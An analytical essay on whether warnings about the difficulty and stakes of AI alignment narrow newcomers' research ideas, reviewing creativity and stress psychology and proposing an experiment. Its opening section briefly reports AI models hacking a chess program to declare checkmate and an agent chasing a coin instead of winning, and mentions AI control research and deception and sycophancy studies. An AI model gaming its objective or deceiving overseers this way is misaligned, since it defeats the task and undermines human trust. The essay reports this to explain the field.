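# Does Stressing the Difficulty and Stakes of AI Alignment Narrow the Ideas Researchers Generate?

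## The claim, and what would count as narrowing

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Newcomers to the problem often hear that it is extremely hard, that human survival depends on it, and that time is short. This message may frighten or discourage them, and they might then think of fewer kinds of solution or settle for projects that feel safe. It may also help, because danger can hold people's attention on a problem, and a warning that the obvious answers fail can lead people to look for others. To decide between these accounts, we need to know what newcomers hear and what a loss of variety in their ideas would look like.

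### What alignment researchers work on

Developers build a modern AI system by training a large neural network on huge amounts of text and then rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. The system can therefore learn something other than what they intended. *Loss of control* (2026), an introduction to the subject from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes two ways this happens. In specification gaming, a system satisfies only the letter of its instructions. For example, when researchers asked some AI models to win at chess, the models hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works in training but fails in other situations. One AI learned to win a video game race in which it always passed a shiny coin. When the coin later appeared off the shortest route,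 the AI veered towards it and sometimes lost.

Alignment researchers pursue many research agendas, which are lines of work with their own assumptions, methods and open questions. Some work on training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Others work on scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. In one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a network, and evaluators test what models can and will do in different scenarios. AI control researchers assume that a model may have bad goals and try to keep it from doing damage anyway. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a series of annual maps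 of the field, organises some 800 links.

How varied the field looks also depends on how one defines it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety ought to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They say researchers tend instead to describe the goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, and so treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. If they are right, some narrowing happens before researchers start generating ideas.

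### What newcomers hear, in five parts

The starkest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. In *The Problem*, an introduction for a wider readership posted in August 2025, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. *The Problem* also says that many of the problems do not appear in weaker, safer systems, so researchers must solve them on the "first critical try".

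80,000 Hours is much less sure of the odds, but it warns readers that the window for developing safeguards "may be narrow, and the stakes are extremely high". Zershaaneh Qureshi, who presented an earlier version of the article in October 2025, used the same sentence. The training organisation BlueDot Impact has taught more than 10,000 people since 2022. On the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course, it describes its courses as the main entry point into the field. As of January 2026, one of that course's opening units, *The technical challenge with AI*, was headed "Building AI safely is hard". The first unit of a follow-on course, *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*, starts with "AGI ruin: a list of lethalities", an essay in which MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives dozens of reasons to expect failure. The next reading is a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano,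 who partly disagrees.

Some introductions are calmer in tone. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which introduces a Harvard course, notes that predictions range from utopia to catastrophe, then turns to measurement and scale.

These texts mix five things that are worth pulling apart, because each could affect a person's thinking differently.

- Threat is the claim that something dangerous is coming, as when MIRI calls extinction the default outcome.
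- Difficulty is how hard the problem is to solve. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, most AI researchers called alignment "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI.
- Stakes are how much is lost if nobody solves it.
- The deadline is how long there is to do so. In a summary of a May 2026 interview with Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, Qureshi passes on one estimate of a 60% chance that AI research is itself automated by the end of 2028, and warns that the window for influence "could be closing fast".
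- The list of failures is the catalogue of ways in which earlier ideas break down.

These parts can occur separately. A question in pure mathematics can be very difficult without putting anyone at risk, while a doctor in an epidemic may face enormous stakes and a tight deadline but already have a treatment that works. Of the five parts, only the list of failures gives information about particular ideas. MIRI's text contains all five, so if a reader came away from it with fewer ideas, we wouldn't know which part was responsible. Such texts often include encouragement too. For example, 80,000 Hours says it is optimistic that the problem is tractable.

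There is some evidence that the message persuades people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience chose to come and there was no comparison group, so we can infer little about other audiences from the size of the shift. Still, the shift was largest among newcomers, whose ideas are in question here.

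### Counting ideas and counting kinds of idea

Psychologists who study creativity often ask an open question, such as what one can do with a brick, and score the answers. *The dual pathway to creativity model* (Nijstad, De Dreu and colleagues, 2010) sets out the usual measures. Fluency is the number of ideas a person produces. Flexibility is the number of different kinds of idea. Originality is how rare an idea is among those others give for the same task. Someone who suggests a wall, a chimney and a garden path has a fluency of three but a flexibility of one, because all three are things to build. Someone who suggests a wall, a weapon and a musical instrument has the same fluency but a flexibility of three.

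Narrowing here means a fall in the variety of ideas that people generate or pursue, whether or not the number of ideas falls. Variety, number and originality are related but not interchangeable. Nijstad and colleagues pooled 20 of their own experiments, with 2,118 participants, and found that fluency (the number of ideas) and flexibility (the number of categories those ideas span) correlated at 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Flexibility correlated with originality at 0.34, though this figure varied a good deal between experiments. Depth, the average number of ideas per category, correlated with originality at 0.12 and hardly at all with flexibility. A person can therefore reach unusual ideas by exploring one category at length, and a researcher who goes from six kinds of idea to two has narrowed without necessarily becoming less original.

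Generating ideas is also a different step from choosing among them. One old theory of creativity, which Nijstad and colleagues trace to the psychologist Donald Campbell, treats it as random variation followed by selective retention. The selection happens both in the inventor's head and in the society that takes up some inventions and ignores others. In the pooled experiments, originality and feasibility correlated at −0.42, so anyone who picks the most feasible ideas from a list will tend to discard the original ones, however varied the list. A newcomer might think of ten approaches and submit the one that a supervisor will recognise. Brick experiments mostly capture how people generate ideas, while the record of what people work on shows only which ideas were chosen.

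A worked example shows how counting can mislead. Suppose a funder receives twenty alignment proposals that fall into five families. In one year each family gets four proposals. In the next the split is 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The number of proposals has not changed, and neither has the number of families, so fluency and flexibility both miss what happened. Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly things spread over categories, does register it:

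H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of proposals in family i. The exponential of H is the effective number of families, the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy. In the even year every share is 0.2, so H is ln 5 and the effective number is 5. In the uneven year the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, so H is about 1.16 and the effective number is about 3.2. If the two lone proposals then join the biggest family, the effective number drops to about 2.2.

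| Split of 20 proposals | Families with any proposal | Entropy H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 1.61 | 5.0 |
| 12, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| 14, 4, 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |

How varied a set of proposals looks depends on how the rater groups them into families. The same twenty proposals will look less varied if interpretability and evaluations count as one family instead of two, so a fair comparison has to fix the families before looking at who proposed what.

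### One researcher's range and the field's

If five researchers wrote the even year's proposals, each working in a different family, each researcher would have an effective number of 1 and the field would have 5. If each instead wrote one proposal in each of the same four families, every researcher's effective number would rise to 4, but the field's would fall from 5 to 4. A message that makes researchers specialise therefore harms the field only if they crowd into the same families.

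The variety of ideas across a whole research area can be measured. In the nearest recent example, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with an equal number of human papers from the same areas, measuring how far apart the ideas in each group were. The AI ideas scored 0.554, 7.5% lower than the human papers' 0.599. Mixing models did not close the gap, since ideas from different language models were only 0.570 apart on average.

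More varied ideas do not always lead to better results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). They sorted every method the agents proposed into families and tracked the entropy across those families. It stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, while scores kept rising, and the breadth of the agents' exploration did not correlate with their performance. But those agents had benchmarks to grade each attempt. Much of alignment concerns systems that do not exist yet, so researchers cannot quickly score proposals for them, and relying on one family of methods is riskier.

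### Narrowing by distortion and narrowing by reasons

MIRI argues that today's methods work by failing repeatedly and learning from the failures, and that this would not be possible with a superintelligent system. Suppose a newcomer reads the argument and drops every project that relies on trial and error. If the argument is sound, those projects were worse, and we should expect anyone who accepts it to pursue a smaller range of projects. This is narrowing by reasons. Whether difficulty does justify concentrating on fewer approaches is a separate and substantial question.

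The newcomer might instead drop the same projects because dread makes it hard to think beyond the first idea, because the deadline favours whatever is quickest to finish, or because everyone else in the cohort has dropped them. This is narrowing by distortion. The effective number is the same in both cases, so no measure of variety can distinguish them.

Two kinds of evidence can help show whether people abandon ideas for technical reasons or because talk of extinction has narrowed their thinking. The first is whether a person has an argument against the abandoned idea that would persuade someone calm. The second is an experiment that gives two groups identical technical content and adds the talk of extinction for only one of them. If that group produces fewer kinds of idea, the technical reasons cannot explain the gap, because both groups had them. One weakness of this test is that the odds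 of extinction are themselves information and could sensibly change which project a person picks. It is harder to see why they should change which ideas come to mind, so it makes sense to measure generating ideas and choosing between them separately.

### The experiment that nobody has published

Experimenters usually report a difference between two groups as an effect size, d, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If readers of a calm introduction produced six kinds of idea on average, readers of an alarming one produced five, and the standard deviation was two, d would be 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a d of 0.5, an experimenter needs about 64 people in each group. For a d of 0.2, each group needs nearly 400.

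An experiment can also show causation, which a correlation alone cannot. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The survey covered instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew more about this idea were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). This could be because reading about the idea makes people worry, because worried people read more, or because a job in safety leads people both to learn about the idea and to worry.

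Field also ran an experiment. Software randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED news story that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Because assignment was random, any later difference between the groups must come from the texts or from luck. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but no effect was statistically significant. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only a large effect (a d of about 0.85), though asking each person twice helps somewhat. Field's result is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic change of opinion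 than against a modest one.

No published experiment appears to have given alignment or machine-learning researchers different accounts of how hard the problem is, or how much is at stake, and then examined the ideas they came up with. Related studies have covered only parts of this design. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks and recorded how readers' perceptions of AI changed. In a 2022 pilot, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Vael Gates and a co-author had 28 machine-learning researchers rate introductory readings. Some disliked the emphasis on fears, but the ratings covered only how likeable, agreeable and informative each reading was. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours, as a benchmark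 for their AI agents. They did not vary how they described the problem's difficulty or importance.

Joining the two halves would not be hard. Researchers have taken part in far more demanding randomised trials. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 participants each spent up to three months carrying out a randomly assigned research idea. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, an hour's work from 128 people, enough to detect a medium effect between two groups, would cost $19,200, and newcomers would presumably charge less. Until someone runs the study, the case for or against narrowing rests on indirect evidence: laboratory experiments with other people and other problems, the behaviour of scientists in real emergencies, and newcomers' accounts of how they chose their work.

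## Threat and anxiety: fewer kinds of idea, or more ideas about the threat

Psychologists have two rival accounts of how learning of a threat, such as human extinction being the default outcome, might affect a newcomer's ideas. In the threat-rigidity account, people under threat fall back on familiar responses. In the motivated-focus account, they concentrate on the threat, so they have more ideas about it and fewer about other things. Both accounts predict narrower thinking about topics unrelated to the threat, which most topics are. Their predictions differ for alignment, because researchers there need ideas about the threat itself.

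### How threat could make people rigid

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations react to threat in much the same way. When something endangers their vital interests, they take in less information, because their attention narrows and they rely on fewer channels. Control also passes to fewer people at higher levels. As a result, they tend to do whatever they have learned best.

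If Staw and colleagues are right, a reading group of machine-learning students who become convinced that AI may soon kill everyone might narrow their reading to a handful of authors, defer more to their most senior member, and propose variations on the training methods they learned in their degrees.

Later writers often leave out the conditions that Staw and colleagues attached to this prediction. They predicted that a group would become more cohesive when it blamed an outside source for the threat and believed it could overcome the threat. Members would then support the leader and press dissenters to conform. If the group blamed itself or expected to fail, cohesion would fall, leaders would lose influence and members would dissent. Taken literally, this oddly implies that MIRI's estimate of a 90% chance of extinction might reduce conformity in a group that believed it, while the more hopeful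 message from 80,000 Hours might increase conformity. No one appears to have tested this.

Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could be useful when conditions change slowly, because a response that worked last time may still be the right one. They thought it does harm when conditions change so much that old lessons no longer apply. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review, reaches a similar view of threats that are large, new and unforeseen. If MIRI is right that today's methods will not carry over to much more capable AI, rigidity would be especially harmful in alignment research.

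The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Staw and colleagues built the theory from existing studies and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the work on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. The studies also used overlapping but different notions of threat, and Staw and colleagues acknowledged that this made their conclusions more speculative. More than forty years later, in *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) still had to ask which threats produce rigidity and when. They found that management scholars use the theory widely but have done little to develop it.

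Some later work does give partial support for narrowing. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a decision. Members who felt threatened by the disagreement, rather than challenged by it, clung more to their initial views and handled information with more bias. The support is only partial because people can refuse to change their minds and still think of many kinds of idea.

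### Two routes to an original idea

Even if threat makes people less flexible, it may not make them less original. In *Hedonic Tone and Activation Level in the Mood–Creativity Link*, De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad (2008) argued that people can reach original ideas through either flexibility or persistence, which they called the dual pathway model. Flexibility means switching between categories and connecting distantly related ideas, while persistence means working hard within a few categories until the obvious ideas run out.

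Suppose someone asks how people can stay healthy. A flexible thinker might move from exercise, the usual category, to injury prevention and suggest repairing faulty bicycle brakes. A persistent thinker might keep listing forms of exercise, starting with "do more sport" and eventually proposing to fit a keyboard with strong string so that typing is hard work. Both ideas are unusual, but only the bicycle brakes add a new category.

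Persistence takes effort because the easy ideas come first, and most people stop after a few of them. It also takes concentration, which people maintain by blocking out thoughts that seem irrelevant, as distant associations usually do at first. Nijstad and colleagues therefore expect some states of mind to raise persistence while lowering flexibility, and they think fear and anxiety do this. The effect on originality is hard to predict, because both persistence and flexibility can produce original ideas. The variety of ideas should fall, though people can also alternate between the two, using a flexible phase to find an approach and a persistent one to explore it.

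In De Dreu and colleagues' first experiment on the model, 58 students at the University of Amsterdam wrote about an event that had made them angry, sad, happy or relaxed. They then had eight minutes to suggest ways to improve teaching in the psychology department. Coders sorted the suggestions into seven categories, such as teaching materials and student facilities, and rated their originality from 1 to 5.

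| Mood | Ideas | Kinds of idea | Ideas per kind | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 13.32 | 3.65 | 3.64 | 2.73 |
| Happy | 11.88 | 4.01 | 2.96 | 2.77 |
| Relaxed | 10.42 | 3.46 | 3.01 | 2.26 |
| Sad | 10.16 | 3.56 | 2.85 | 2.06 |

Angry and happy students had more original ideas than sad and relaxed ones. De Dreu and colleagues attribute this to anger and happiness being activating moods, which rouse people. The angry students also had more ideas per kind than any other group, as expected from the persistence route. The number of kinds did not differ significantly between moods, but with about 15 students in each group, only a large difference would have shown.

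The row on anger is a poor guide to how frightened people will perform, because anger usually moves people towards its object, while anxiety moves them away. *The relationship between anger and creative performance* (2025), which pooled many studies, found that anger tends to raise creative performance, especially when the ideas are harmful, but the results for fear are different.

### What the pooled studies found about fear and stress

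*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) averaged 102 effect sizes from earlier studies. People in positive moods were somewhat more creative than people in neutral ones (a correlation of 0.15). Negative moods as a group made almost no difference (−0.03), but specific moods differed. Sadness had no association with creativity, whereas fear and anxiety went with lower creativity, especially when researchers measured flexibility. With a few exceptions, the results held in both experiments and correlational studies, and among both students and other adults. This is the most direct evidence in the mood literature that fear narrows people's thinking.

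Byron and Khazanchi (2011), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship of State and Trait Anxiety*, similarly found across 59 independent samples that more anxious people did worse on creative tasks. How much worse depended on the task's complexity, whether it used words or pictures, and whether the anxiety was a passing state or a lasting trait. They think that anxiety and creative work compete for the same mental capacity. This mechanism is simpler than threat rigidity, since anxious people may just have less attention to spare and may not be especially drawn to old habits.

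Unlike studies of mood, experiments on stress can show that the source of the stress matters. Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian (2010) pooled 82 samples from 76 experiments. People who expected mild evaluation were more creative than the control groups, but people who expected severe evaluation were less creative. The less control people had, the less creative they were.

The most recent of these analyses, Huang and Yu's *The double-edged sword of stress* (2025), found that experimentally induced stress lowered creativity, with an average effect of d = −0.20. Social-evaluative threats, in which other people may judge you badly, had an effect of −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Within that group, tests and severe evaluation reduced creativity, mild evaluation did not, and competition tended to increase it slightly. Stressors that did not involve other people's judgement, including time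 pressure and physical stress, had a much larger effect of −0.45. Among adults, time pressure reduced creativity most, and creativity changed little under the other stressors.

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.20 means the average stressed person would score at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group instead of the 50th. If you picked one person at random from each group, the stressed one would have the higher score about 44% of the time. In the teaching experiment, students came up with about 3.7 kinds of idea on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.4. A drop of 0.20 standard deviations would mean about 0.3 fewer kinds per student, or one fewer for every three or four students.

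An effect this small is hard to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the four-in-five chance of detection. Applied to Huang and Yu's averages, the formula gives these group sizes:

| Stressors in Huang and Yu's analysis | d | Percentile of the average stressed person | People needed per group |
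|---|---|---|---|
| Social-evaluative threats | −0.08 | 47th | about 2,450 |
| All stressors together | −0.20 | 42nd | about 390 |
| Non-social stressors | −0.45 | 33rd | about 80 |

An experiment with groups as small as Field's would detect an effect of d = 0.20 about one time in ten. We would therefore learn very little from a few small studies that found no narrowing, or even from a few that did, because in samples that small a result can reach significance only if it exaggerates the effect.

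None of the stressors in these analyses closely matches a warning about extinction. The nearest may be lack of control. A reader who concludes that a handful of companies will decide everything, and that nothing a newcomer does will matter, is in roughly the situation that consistently lowered creativity in the experiments. A reader who worries about how a fellowship panel will judge a proposal faces evaluation, which seems to harm creativity mainly when it is severe. Worry about being left out of a small field may matter too. Zhang, Lin and Sun (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between social exclusion and creativity*, found a correlation of −0.19 across 22,781 people, though exclusion may not cause the lower creativity.

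These four analyses of mood, anxiety and stress probably share many of the same underlying studies, so they are less independent than they look. Their shared finding is that fear and severe stress reduce creativity a little. But in a typical mood experiment, as in the one on teaching, the feeling comes from one task and the ideas from another. Someone who has just relived a frightening memory may be slow to think of uses for a brick because they are still thinking about the memory. Both accounts of threat can explain that. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to ask frightened people for ideas about whatever frightened them.

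### The case for motivated focus

*Conflict and creativity* (De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) compared people who approached a dispute as a conflict with people who approached it as a chance to cooperate. Two of its experiments measured the breadth of people's mental categories. Psychologists often do this by asking how well an odd example fits a category, such as a camel in the category of vehicles, and treat a generous answer as a sign of flexible thinking. People with a conflict mindset had broader categories when the material concerned conflict, and narrower ones when it did not. In three more experiments, people with a conflict mindset also came up with more competitive tactics, and more original ones. The increase was largest among those who felt little need for a quick, definite answer.

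De Dreu and Nijstad concluded that people in a conflict mindset directed their mental effort at the conflict and away from other matters. If threat simply made people rigid, these participants should have thought narrowly about everything, including the conflict.

*Creative responses to imminent threats* (Cheng, Baas and De Dreu, 2018) tested a stronger threat than an unfriendly negotiation. Participants saw photographs of attackers armed with guns, knives and other weapons, who were threatening either the viewer or someone else. In the first study, 134 participants chose between pairs of ready-made responses, such as lying still on the floor or convincing the attacker that they had the wrong person. When a pair included a response that earlier raters had found both original and useful, participants chose it 68% of the time if the attacker was threatening them and 65% of the time if the attacker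 was threatening someone else. In a second study, with 239 participants, the figures were 70% and 63%. People who faced the attack themselves also judged the original responses more likely to work, which helped explain why they chose them.

The third study is the most relevant to alignment because its 328 participants had to think of the responses themselves. Each saw seven photographs and had 12 seconds to type what they would do, and half got an extra 10 seconds to think beforehand. Raters gave the responses an average originality of 1.68 out of 5 when the attack was aimed at the viewer, compared with 1.36 when it was aimed at someone else, which is a large difference (d of about 0.95). But responses to attacks on the viewer were less useful (3.37 against 3.63). Responses that scored at least 3 for both originality and usefulness were rare in both groups, but participants who saw attacks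 aimed at themselves produced three times as many, an average of 0.43 per person against 0.14.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted the responses into eight kinds, including fighting, fleeing, freezing, seeking help and cooperating with the attacker. Their averages give an effective number of kinds of about 4.3 for people under attack and 3.9 for people watching someone else under attack. If anything, personal danger spread the responses out slightly rather than narrowing them, mainly because fewer people chose to cooperate and more chose to flee.

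This is some of the best evidence for motivated focus, but it is seriously limited because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the studies had no control group without a threat. The experiments show that people respond more originally to danger aimed at them than to danger aimed at someone else, but not whether they would be more original still with no danger at all. The absolute scores are also a reason for caution. In the first study, people preferred the more useful response in 73% of the relevant pairs and the more original one in only 53%. In the third, cooperating, fleeing and fighting made up 83% of responses.

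Other work from the same researchers suggests that threat also changes which ideas people have. Baas and colleagues (2019), in *Why Social Threat Motivates Malevolent Creativity*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate with the other or exploit them. Some participants stood to lose a lot of money if the other player exploited them, and others only a little. Afterwards, 113 people thought of uses for a brick in one study, and 79 people thought of negotiation tactics in another. In both studies, those with more to lose had more hostile ideas, such as using the brick as a weapon or intimidating the other side. They had fewer harmless ideas only in the brick study.

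Cheng's doctoral thesis, *Creativity under the gun* (2017), covered health threats as well as violent ones. Cheng found that threat raised creativity for ideas that would help people deal with that particular threat, but had no general effect on creativity.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers, most of them in Amsterdam, so tests by other groups would be valuable. But the same researchers also produced the meta-analysis in which fear lowered flexibility, and they don't treat the two findings as contradictory. Someone can be less flexible in general and still work harder and more inventively on the threat they face.

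Research on avoidance motivation, the drive to prevent something bad rather than gain something good, helps explain how threat affects creativity. Threatening situations usually bring out this drive. *Effects of optimism on creativity under approach and avoidance motivation* (Icekson, Roskes and Moran, 2014) describes abundant evidence that it reduces creativity. In one experiment, people thought of less creative uses for a brick while extending an arm, as if pushing something away, than while bending it, as if pulling something closer. *Necessity is the mother of invention* (Roskes, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2012) argues that avoidance motivation can nevertheless stimulate creativity through effort. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of that work, participants found quite innovative ways to avoid losing money.

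If creativity under threat takes effort, it also takes time and energy. In four experiments, reported in *Time Pressure Undermines Performance More Under Avoidance Than Approach Motivation*, Roskes, Elliot and colleagues found that hurrying people hurt their performance more when they were trying to avoid a bad outcome than when they were pursuing a good one. A message that both frightens and hurries people may therefore keep them from making the effort they need to be inventive.

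### What each account predicts for alignment

If motivated focus is right, alarmed newcomers should have more ideas, and more unusual ones, about how to prevent an AI catastrophe, but fewer about other things. If threat rigidity is right, they should rely on a few familiar kinds of idea on every topic, including AI.

However, good ideas about alignment may come from subjects that seem unrelated to it. The proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge resembles a trial more than it resembles most machine learning. To come up with it, someone thinking about dangerous AI has to let something like a trial come to mind before knowing that trials are relevant.

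It is uncertain whether motivated focus would help researchers draw on distant fields. In De Dreu and Nijstad's experiments, people in a conflict mindset had broader categories for conflict-related material, and by analogy an alarmed researcher might see more things as relevant to AI risk. But if fear works through persistence, as the dual pathway model suggests, concentration will filter out distant associations before the researcher can judge them. This filtering seems more likely to be the stronger effect at the beginning, because a link between a courtroom and a neural network only looks relevant after somebody has made it. An alarmed newcomer could then produce many original variations on interpretability or oversight and still miss the fields that might have supplied a different approach.

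The experiments on hostile ideas suggest that threat may also change which kinds of ideas people favor. In the photograph study, people under attack proposed fewer cooperative responses than people who watched someone else under attack, an average of 3.0 out of seven against 3.9. If something similar happens in alignment, alarmed newcomers would be drawn more to containing, monitoring and outwitting AI systems and less to cooperating with them. That shift might be sensible if AI systems do turn out to be dangerous. It would be a distortion only if it went further than people's reasons supported.

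| What researchers could measure in alarmed newcomers | Threat rigidity | Motivated focus |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of idea about alignment | Fewer | As many or more |
| Kinds of idea about an unrelated topic | Fewer | Fewer |
| Alignment ideas borrowed from distant fields | Fewer | Unclear |
| Share of ideas about defence and containment | Higher only if those ideas are already familiar | Higher |

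The first two rows of the table suggest an easy addition to the missing experiment on calm and alarming introductions. Researchers could ask everyone for ideas about alignment and then for uses of a brick. Threat rigidity would be the better explanation if the alarmed group had fewer kinds of idea on both tasks. If that group had fewer on the brick but as many or more on alignment, the result would favour motivated focus. An experimenter who used only the brick would see narrowing under either explanation, and might wrongly conclude that alarm is bad for alignment research.

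The field's ideas could also narrow in a way that no test of individuals would reveal. If every newcomer reads the same vivid account of a deceptive superintelligence and focuses on it, each might have several inventive ideas about that danger, but the field could still neglect other ways AI might go wrong.

### Does it help to see the problem as a challenge?

The same warning can frighten one reader and energise another. Psychologists who study stress attribute the difference to how people judge their resources against the demands of the situation. People are in a challenge state when they think their resources match or exceed the demands, and in a threat state when they think the demands exceed their resources. Demands include danger, uncertainty and effort, while resources include skill, knowledge and support from other people.

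An alarming introduction to alignment raises all of those demands. It adds to readers' resources only if it also teaches them something they can use or convinces them that others will help. Two introductions could therefore give the same estimate of the risk but leave their readers in quite different states of mind.

People who saw a task as a challenge tended to perform slightly better on it, with a correlation of 0.16 across the 62 studies and 7,418 participants that Hase, Nietschke and colleagues (2025) pooled in *The Effects of Challenge and Threat States on Performance Outcomes*. Results varied, and the correlation in a new study in a comparable setting could fall anywhere from −0.13 to 0.43. A cardiovascular index of challenge was a slightly weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.10. Most of the studies observed people's states without changing them, so skill may explain part of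 the correlation, since skilled people have good reason to feel up to a task. The tasks included mathematics, video games, exams, darts and golf, and none is listed as a test of generating ideas.

Randomised trials are better evidence that changing how people see stress changes what they do. In many of these trials, researchers told participants that a racing heart or anxiety could help them perform. *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) combined 35 trials with 5,638 participants and found an average improvement of d = 0.23. Small trials reported suspiciously large benefits, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.14, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

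Only one of the studies used a creativity task, and in that study the benefit depended on the kind of feedback participants received. *System‐failing creativity in health care* proposes that a challenge response can lead to creativity through either flexibility or persistence, but this is a theoretical argument about health workers facing failures in their systems. People who feel challenged might still solve set problems slightly better without generating more kinds of idea.

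This research is useful for alignment courses because it separates the facts about a task from the way people interpret their reaction to it. The researchers did not tell students that an exam would be easy. A course could likewise keep its estimate of the danger and its account of the difficulty, and add that feeling nervous about them is normal and can help. The expected benefit is small, but adding this would take little effort.

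### From students with bricks to researchers with careers

Most participants in these experiments were students who spent seconds or minutes on questions that anyone can answer, while alignment researchers spend years on questions that few people understand. Nijstad and colleagues say their model is mainly about everyday creativity. They suggest that major discoveries may involve the same mental processes, but their experiments cannot establish this. Baas also stressed in an interview for PsyPost's *Social threat unlocks the dark side of creativity, study finds* that the findings about hostile ideas came from simple tasks.

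Some of the differences between laboratory experiments and real research suggest that the experiments overstate the problem. Persistence helps late, after the obvious ideas have run out, and the brainstorming tasks that Nijstad and colleagues pooled lasted between 4 and 20 minutes. In the photograph study, ten extra seconds raised average originality from 1.47 to 1.57. A researcher who has months can get much further past the obvious ideas. Researchers also calm down, read papers from other fields and talk to colleagues who have different ideas, none of which a frightened student alone in a cubicle can do.

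Other differences point the opposite way. The fear from recalling a frightening memory fades within the hour, but someone may believe for years that AI will probably kill them. *Why Is Avoidance Motivation Problematic, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Roskes, Elliot and De Dreu) links long periods of avoidance motivation to exhaustion and lower well-being. If creativity under threat depends on sustained effort, exhaustion would gradually undermine it. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied creative work during layoffs, describe earlier research in which shrinking organisations became more fearful, less trusting and more rigid. Employees there faced a lasting threat in their jobs, which is closer to an alignment researcher's situation than looking at a photograph is. But layoffs also break up teams and cut budgets, so fear may not have caused the rigidity.

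The range of ideas people produce also depends on what they know. Almost everyone knows enough about bricks to think of several kinds of use for one, but a person three weeks into an alignment course may know only the four or five agendas on the syllabus. If threat makes people fall back on what they know best, it should narrow newcomers' ideas more than experts', because newcomers know less. But a beginner's short list might equally reflect limited training rather than fear, so an experiment would need to compare people with the same training.

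A small effect could matter more when a researcher is choosing a project. Suppose anxiety keeps a newcomer from thinking of one kind of idea in the week they choose a project, and they then work on that project for three years. Even if their mood recovers completely and their persistence makes the work original, they may never consider the kind of idea they missed. The loss is much less serious if they revisit the choice every few months.

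Reading about AI risk may also not frighten people much. The stress experiments used tests, deadlines or physical discomfort, which cause stress directly, whereas a text has to persuade its readers first. Field's texts barely raised concern about AI, and people can be concerned about a risk without feeling afraid. If an alarming introduction caused real stress in half of its readers and none in the rest, an effect of −0.20 among the stressed half would become about −0.10 across the whole group. An experimenter would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting that effect, and with 390 per group would miss it about seven times out of ten.

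## Being told that a problem is very hard

An introduction to alignment can convince readers that the problem is extremely hard without frightening them. That belief alone could change how long they keep looking for ideas, which ones they pursue, and how they judge their own ability. Psychologists have run many experiments on difficulty, but they use the word for three different things. An experimenter may set a demanding target, such as a high number of ideas. The task itself may be hard, so that ideas come slowly. Or the experimenter may tell people before they start that a task is hard or may have no solution.

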